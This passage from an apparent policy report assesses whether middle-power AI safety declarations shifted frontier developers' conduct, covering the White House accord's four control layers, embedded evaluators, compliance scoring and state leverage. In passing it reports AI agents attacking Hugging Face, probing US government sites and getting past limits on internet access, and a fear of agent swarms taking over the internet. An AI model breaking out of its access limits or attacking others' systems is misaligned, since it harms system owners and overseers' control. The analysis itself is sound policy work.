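Some critics think that governments sign declarations to avoid harder work at home. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, did not object to the contents of the Paris Declaration. But he said in Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* that non-binding statements don't replace serious regulation, and that Carney "doesn't seem to like actual regulators". In Australia, Rebecca Johnson, an evaluation expert at the University of Sydney, made a similar complaint after the Medicare breach: "Currently, we have no federal oversight of AI models." She wanted the Office of AI to make developers operating in Australia follow Australian rules, and to check the methods agents use as well as whether they complete their tasks.

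Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, had in effect answered this criticism in September by pointing to proposed rules for AI chatbots and a $150 million investment in Yoshua Bengio's work on safer AI, according to Global News' *Canada working ‘alongside’ partners on AI safety, minister says* (2026). The Australian government can likewise point to its institute, which began testing frontier systems before the Call, and to a planned framework for how federal agencies automate decisions.

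These replies show that both governments were doing something at home, but they don't really answer the critics, who want binding rules for the companies that build frontier models. Chatbot rules may protect Canadian teenagers, and Bengio's research may one day make models safer, but neither requires developers to test a model before release or to report a break-in. An Australian institute can test a model without any power over its developer, so Johnson's complaint still applies.

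The stronger accusation, that signing replaces legislation, needs more evidence. Neither government is known to have dropped a bill because it had signed a declaration. The Paris declaration also didn't prompt Canada's chatbot rules or Australia's institute, which predate it. So far, the two governments' domestic policies look much as they would have without the signatures.

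## Whether frontier developers changed their behaviour

In 2026 frontier developers agreed to let in outside evaluators, accepted audits and reported some of their models' break-ins, all of which smaller states had asked for. Most of these steps had a more direct cause than any declaration, such as an incident at the company or pressure from the US government. The opening section's four questions, on timing, earlier plans, non-signatories and rival causes, help separate these influences.

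### The seven cases

| Case | Conduct sought | What developers did | When | Strength of the link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | Publish a safety framework; stop if a risk is intolerable | Twelve of twenty signatories published; Anthropic dropped its own pledge to pause | Mostly by February 2025; February 2026 | Good for publishing, because most frameworks came between the promise and its deadline. None for stopping |
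| The Network | Nothing directly, since it writes for evaluators | No known adoption of its methods | 2024 to 2026 | None shown |
| Singapore | Joint testing, early access, prompt incident alerts | Google joined trials; OpenAI promised alerts but said it already gave them | By October 2026 | Good for the joint work, weak for the alerts, none for access |
| UK AISI | Early access to models, repair of flaws | OpenAI, Google and Anthropic gave access, though Anthropic withheld one model; companies repaired flaws, by the institute's account | Up to November 2026 | Good for repairs in general, unproven for any named product |
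| EU code of practice | Risk assessment, outside evaluation, incident reports | 21 companies signed all of it; OpenAI and Anthropic filed incident reports and answered questions | From July 2025; August to November 2026 | Strong for answering the Commission. Unknown for the models, because the full reports are confidential |
| The Call | Testing before release, independent evaluation | Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to admit embedded evaluators; six American companies accepted outside auditors | 12 and 29 September 2026 | None for the pledges, which came first. Possible but undocumented for the audits |
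| Paris Declaration | A shared repository, shutdown mechanisms, incident sharing | Ten companies signed; no public repository by early December | November 2026 | None yet |

No declaration by smaller states has had as clear an effect on a developer as the American order of June 2026, which stopped foreign access to Anthropic's best models. Less than two weeks earlier, according to Winter-Levy's *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (2026), Anthropic had extended its Mythos model to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries. Anthropic nevertheless complied with the order.

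The Seoul commitments and the European code come closest to having changed developers' behaviour. Companies that signed at Seoul accepted a deadline for publishing safety frameworks, and the European Commission can fine a company that ignores its requests for information. The start-up Magic published a framework without having signed at Seoul, so the commitments were probably not the only reason companies published frameworks.

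There may have been influence even where the finding is "none shown". An engineer at OpenAI, for example, may have read the Network's guidance and corrected a scoring program without anyone outside the company knowing. But a government that wants credit for such changes has to find some evidence of them.

### What had already happened by 21 September

When the Call asked for testing before release, the American government already had a scheme for it. On 2 June Donald Trump signed an order setting up a voluntary federal review of "covered frontier models" before release, as PPC Land (2026) reported. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the order, according to Fortune (2026). The leading developers also had their own testing programmes and arrangements with outside testers.

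On 18 August, after its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some training of its latest models, Axios reported. Anthropic wrote on 31 August that it had paused some of its riskier training environments for several weeks. No group of states had asked either company to pause training.

The most important promise came on 12 September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to permanent access for outside evaluators in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Nolan (2026) reported the commitment the same day in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*. These embedded evaluators work inside a developer with access like an employee's but don't answer to it. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Amodei wanted them to be able to report incidents,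 examine a model's alignment during training, and check whether staff follow safety practices.

In one respect, this goes further than the pre-release tests the Call's leaders asked for nine days later, because an embedded evaluator could notice a badly sealed test environment months earlier. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the idea great and promised that "we will do the same".

Amodei's main stated reasons were AI's growing ability to improve itself and the Hugging Face attack, according to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development*. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet. Both companies were also under pressure because they were preparing to sell shares to the public and a growing number of American lawmakers wanted new rules.

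Competition for staff may explain why OpenAI followed so quickly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice had made them choose Anthropic. He writes that after a few recruits have done so, the other companies almost always become more interested in that practice. This account flatters Anthropic, but the mechanism is plausible and could work without a foreign government's involvement.

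The Call cannot have caused the August pauses, and almost certainly did not cause the September pledges, because it came after both. A leaked draft could in principle have prompted Amodei, but Norway and Finland seem to have organised the Call in a hurry, which makes an early leak unlikely. People at AI companies probably influenced the Call instead, since Støre said that he and Stubb were responding to them.

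Governments may still have influenced developers more gradually. They had praised independent testing since the Bletchley summit, and UK AISI had given companies several years of practice at letting outsiders examine their models. Without that experience, Amodei might have found it harder to persuade his own staff to accept his proposal. This is a reasonable guess, but no direct evidence supports it, and American testers such as METR had given companies similar practice.

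The Call could also have helped to hold the companies to their pledges. Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the AI commentator Zvi writes that the commitment "has not entirely survived contact with reality". He says the developers are letting evaluators in but not showing them everything an employee would see, partly to protect intellectual property. The Call's signatories, who wanted evaluators to have "sufficient access", could ask about this gap, but none is known to have done so.

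### The accord and the duty to report

OpenAI paused training again within days of the Call. By 25 September it had stopped other training and tool use with its most capable models. One explanation is that an OpenAI agent had got past the limits on its internet access on 20 September, the day before the Call came out. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed American government sites over the summer. On either account, OpenAI paused because it had lost control of its agents, not because of the Call.

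The White House accord of 29 September is a harder case, because it came eight days after the Call and covers some of the same ground. Trump signed it with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of control:

1. The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and makes sure that they don't break into other systems.
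2. An internal team checks that these controls work and gets problems fixed.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator checks them again.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports from both and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The first layer is more relevant to the summer's break-ins than anything in the Call. But the accord is voluntary. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Trump called it "morally binding". The accord doesn't appoint a common auditor or set a testing method, and it leaves the companies to work out standards at regular meetings. A company could therefore choose a lenient auditor and still comply.

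The Call may have contributed to the accord if the White House wanted to show that American companies could police themselves without the international institution that Norway and Finland had in mind. Trump had attacked "globalist" control of AI a week earlier, so he was clearly thinking about foreign proposals. But Amodei's essay, the American break-ins and pressure from Congress could all have produced the same accord. In November Amodei linked his plan to the accord and to the American incident hotline with China. The only governments he mentioned in that passage were those of the United States and China.

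All five of the developers that Epoch AI considers best-resourced signed the accord, but only OpenAI and Anthropic signed in Paris six weeks later. Google, Meta and xAI thus made their own president a voluntary promise about outside checks, but did not make one to a group of smaller states. The two texts are similar enough to suggest that the three companies cared who was asking, though they may have objected to the wording in Paris.

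On 9 October Trump's new AI task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models. The Australian and Singaporean governments wanted much the same, and the Call had asked governments to share such reports. But OpenAI's agents had got into American government sites, which is again a strong alternative explanation for the requirement. Even if companies comply, an Australian health agency will benefit only if the US government passes the report on.

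In October, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the government would consider how to legally require reports of serious AI incidents, according to Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026). If Parliament passes such a law and companies then report break-ins to the government by the legal deadline, those reports will be much better evidence of influence than a promise to share information promptly.

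A March 2026 research paper from Chatham House, the British foreign-policy institute, had largely predicted this pattern. It argues that governments had foresight about AI but failed to coordinate because the United States and China put national advantage first and middle powers couldn't close the gap in capability. The paper says states and companies should prepare for a crisis and use it to reach agreements that were impossible before.

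The summer's break-ins were hardly a catastrophe, but more promises followed in three months than in the previous two years of summits. That supports the paper's argument. Declarations can still be useful, since a government that has already agreed on a reporting form can offer it the week after an incident.

### How companies kept earlier promises to the White House

The accord's effect depends on whether the companies keep it, and their record of keeping promises to the White House is mixed. In July 2023 seven companies promised the Biden administration that they would take eight kinds of action on AI safety, security and public trust. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all sixteen companies on these commitments.

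The researchers split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording, such as whether a company uses outside red teams or reports its models' limitations. They looked for evidence in each company's own publications up to the end of 2024 and gave a point for each indicator with sufficient evidence. A language model helped them search, but people reviewed the documents and awarded the points.

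The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, at 13 per cent. The six highest scores, all at least 60 per cent, went to the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. Companies that signed earlier also tended to score higher.

The sixteen companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average score of 17 per cent. This commitment has three indicators, covering cybersecurity, detecting insider threats, and limiting who can access the weights. If each counts equally, the companies earned 8 of 48 possible points. Eleven companies, including Meta, Nvidia and Cohere, earned none.

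These scores measure what companies publish, which isn't always what they do. Suppose Larch, the hypothetical developer, guards its weights very well but publishes nothing about it, since a description might help a thief. Larch would score 0 out of 3, while a rival with ordinary security would score 2 for describing its insider programme and access limits. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that only one of the eight commitments required public reporting, so a company could keep the others and still score badly. Some of the commitments were also a better fit for companies that build models than for those that mainly use them.

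The scores also don't show whether the promises changed anything, because Wang and colleagues didn't score the companies' behaviour before July 2023 or score companies that had made no promises. OpenAI may have scored well because it was already doing most of what it promised. Wang and colleagues recommend, among other reforms, that companies report six months after making a promise on what they did to keep it, partly to clarify whether they did anything they wouldn't have done anyway. The Paris signatories didn't set a date for such a report.

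A newer review by Stelling and colleagues, published in December 2025, is in some ways stricter because it judged the quality of the companies' safety frameworks rather than whether evidence existed for each promise. A company could do well in Wang and colleagues' assessment by having a public policy, but badly in this one if the policy is weak.

Neither study could check companies' practices from the inside, and even a good document may not be the one staff follow. Zvi points out that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for California's law alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. He takes this as a sign that a company will, if necessary, submit one document for the law and keep another "for real". A legal text and an internal policy serve different purposes, so having both doesn't prove bad faith, but an outside evaluator would need to see how the company actually makes decisions.

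### Leverage that states have hardly used

Smaller states have mostly asked developers to change their behaviour, although some could put pressure on those that refuse. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a call for applications for about $10 million in grants, lists these states' sources of leverage, including market power, a role in the chip supply chain, capital and skilled officials. The foundation has an obvious stake in the idea that this leverage matters, but it can also point to what such governments have already done, such as the EU's binding rules and Britain's creation of the first AI safety institute.

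#### Market access

Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr make the most direct proposal, in an essay summarised in PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026). They want middle powers to make access to their combined markets conditional on pre-release testing and independent audits. More than thirty political leaders had endorsed the Call by the end of October, so the potential market was growing.

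The countries have to combine their markets because a single market may be worth less to a developer than the cost of testing. Suppose Larch, a frontier developer, earns $10 million a year in profit in each of twelve countries, and a proper outside test costs it $40 million a year. If only one country demands the test, Larch loses less by leaving. If all twelve demand it and accept the same result, leaving would save Larch $40 million but lose it $120 million, so it stays and pays for the test. If each country insists on its own test, the total cost is $480 million and Larch leaves all twelve.

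A common technical standard is therefore more valuable than it seems, because it lets small markets act as one larger market. So far only the EU has used a large common market to back a rule for frontier developers. The Call's other signatories have made no joint threat to restrict sales, and each would be tempted to abandon one if Larch offered to build a data centre in its country.

#### Public purchasing

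A government can also refuse to buy a model for its ministries until the developer shows an independent test result. This may not require a new law, and the developer can't easily call it censorship or protectionism, because the government is only choosing what to buy. Japan already includes testing requirements in its purchasing checks.

But the amounts are small compared with a frontier developer's worldwide revenue, and a ministry that rejects the best model may be left with a worse one. Purchasing conditions are most likely to work for demands that developers can easily meet, such as prompt notice of incidents. Larch wouldn't delay a global launch to keep a contract with one health ministry, but it might well agree to telephone the ministry within two days of a break-in.

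#### Chip-making equipment

The Netherlands has the most impressive leverage. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and as OpenCanada's *Canada Can Become Critical to the World* puts it, "pretty much nobody else can make these machines". The Dutch government signed the Call and the Paris Declaration, but it has never made ASML's exports depend on how OpenAI or Google tests a model. It has restricted exports to China, largely because the United States urged it to.

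The threat would be hard to carry out. ASML sells to chip makers, mostly in Asia, not to AI developers, so an export ban would first hurt chip makers that have done nothing wrong. Developers would keep the chips they already have and would not feel the shortage for many months. ASML's machines also contain American technology, and American export rules cover some equipment made abroad, so the US government could respond with export restrictions of its own.

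Many of the countries with a place in the chip supply chain have also joined Pax Silica, the American initiative. Brookings, an American think tank, sees this as the default for middle powers that haven't built their own framework. The EU joined in June, but only after France initially opposed it, so even the best-organised bloc disagreed about how to use its place in the supply chain.

#### Energy and sites

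Frontier developers need a lot of electricity and land, and some signatories have both. OpenCanada suggests that Canada's clean power, space and cold climate could give it more influence with partners. A host could also write safety conditions into a permit. For example, the permit could ban testing a cyber-capable model at the site unless an inspected barrier separates the model from the internet. Inspectors would then have a legal right to enter the building.

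The best time for a government to ask for a condition is before construction, while the company still wants the permit. But other countries are competing for the project at that stage, and a developer that dislikes the condition can build elsewhere, including in the United States and the Gulf states, which are keen to have it. No signatory of the Call has announced a condition of this kind.

#### Testing skill

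The last source of leverage is testing, which states use regularly, though more as an attraction than as a threat. OpenCanada wants Canada to become a place where governments and banks have AI systems checked, and points to Yoshua Bengio's research organisation, LawZero, which has received $300 million from the Canadian and German governments. A respected tester can influence what customers believe about a product. But an institute that refuses to test a model loses information about it and does the company little harm, so refusal is a weak threat.

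#### Why states hold back

Fear of retaliation is probably the main reason governments rarely use any of this. *Capability club*, a paper from the European Council on Foreign Relations, warns that the United States has already used its technological dominance to demand trade and regulatory concessions from Britain. Governments can easily estimate the cost of an American tariff, but nobody can tell them how much safer their country would be if Google tested its models for another two weeks.

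Governments also need the same leverage for other purposes. Winter-Levy recommends finding a strong position in the supply chain, mainly so that Washington will hesitate to cut a country off from the best models. *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (Chatham House, June 2026) described two paths for middle powers shut out of those models: alignment and coordination. A Dutch or Japanese government that has used its position to secure access can't easily threaten to use it again over safety tests.

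A threat's credibility also depends on what Winter-Levy calls the "frontier premium", the gap between the best systems and cheap or downloadable alternatives. If the gap is small, Kenya can tell a developer to leave because its hospitals will manage with another model, but if it is large, the hospitals lose more than the developer does. States can therefore most easily refuse a frontier model when it is only slightly better than the alternatives, and such a model is likely to be less dangerous than one that is far ahead. Control over chip equipment becomes more valuable as the gap grows, but few states have that control.

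### Would a call to pause change anything?

A policy adviser told the June meeting in Ottawa that nothing would happen if Mark Carney called for a pause. That is probably right, because Canada has no frontier developer to stop and no large share of the market. According to BetaKit, the adviser went on to argue that it would take a coalition of middle powers to make such a statement matter.

A coalition's membership makes a great difference. The Call's signatories include the Netherlands and the European Commission, but not Japan or South Korea, which supply much of the world's chip-making material and memory, or Taiwan, where most of the best chips are made. A coalition that included all of these could in theory slow the growth of computing power. But several of its governments would depend on the United States for their defence, so it would be most likely to break up when it was needed.

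A pause is also the hardest thing to ask for. Amodei, who wants slower progress, still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might get ahead. A coalition would have a better chance with demands that companies already partly accept. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to give evaluators access, and all the leading American developers have accepted outside auditors. If twenty governments required an auditor's report before a model went on sale, they would be asking for something the companies have agreed, at least on paper, to produce.

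Chatham House's October article takes a similar middle position. It describes the Call as "just a call to action", but says it may be a sign that middle powers are creating the tools and networks they need. Whether that proves right depends on what the signatories do next. A group that agreed on a common reporting deadline and a penalty would have more effect on OpenAI than a larger group that agreed only that reporting is important.

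### The landmine treaty

Canada has led a coalition of this kind before. In October 1996 its foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa within about a year to sign a ban on anti-personnel landmines. Canada, Norway, Austria, South Africa and others were frustrated with a disarmament forum where any large power could block a decision, so they negotiated outside it. In December 1997, 122 states signed the Mine Ban Convention. The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan did not join.

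Some states that stayed out of the treaty changed their behaviour anyway. Open international trade in these mines nearly ended. The United States stopped producing them, hardly used them in its later wars, and in 2014 adopted a policy of not using them outside the Korean peninsula. Campaigners credit the stigma the treaty created, and this seems mostly right.

The treaty does less well on the four questions than its supporters might like. The US Congress had stopped exports of the mines in 1992, five years before any country signed the treaty, and the American military had other weapons for many of the same jobs. The change in US policy also depended on who was president. Donald Trump loosened the policy in 2020, and Joe Biden tightened it in 2022 but in 2024 approved supplying mines to Ukraine, a member of the treaty. Russia has laid mines in Ukraine on an enormous scale.

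Singapore Technologies Engineering is a closer parallel to frontier AI developers. It made such mines, and Singapore did not join the convention. Norway's state oil fund excluded the company from its investments in 2002 for making them, and in 2015 the company announced that it had left the business. Thirteen years is too long to give the fund much of the credit, but other investors and campaigners had applied the same pressure, and the company stopped even though Singapore never signed. If OpenAI and Anthropic go ahead with their share sales, Norway could use the fund, now among the world's largest shareholders, to attach a consequence to the Call without a vote at the United Nations.

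The comparison does show that mid-sized states can set a norm without the largest powers and that outsiders may partly follow it. It also shows that a small group with a deadline can move fast, since Axworthy's invitation led to a signed treaty in fourteen months.

The comparison with the Ottawa landmine treaty fails in other ways. Many of the states that signed it owned mines and could make the treaty work by destroying them, and together they have destroyed more than fifty million. Norway and Finland have no frontier models to give up, so they are trying to change only what others do. Landmines are also easy to recognise, and the treaty bans them outright, giving states four years to destroy stocks and ten to clear the ground. The Call's signatories would first have to agree which models are dangerous and what test result proves it.

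The larger difference is that the holdouts want AI more than they wanted landmines. Generals in Washington could do without landmines, but the American government regards leadership in AI as essential to its power. Even members of the landmine treaty turned away from it when the weapon began to look necessary. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Finland all decided to leave after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Finland's withdrawal took effect in January 2026, eight months before its president launched the Call.
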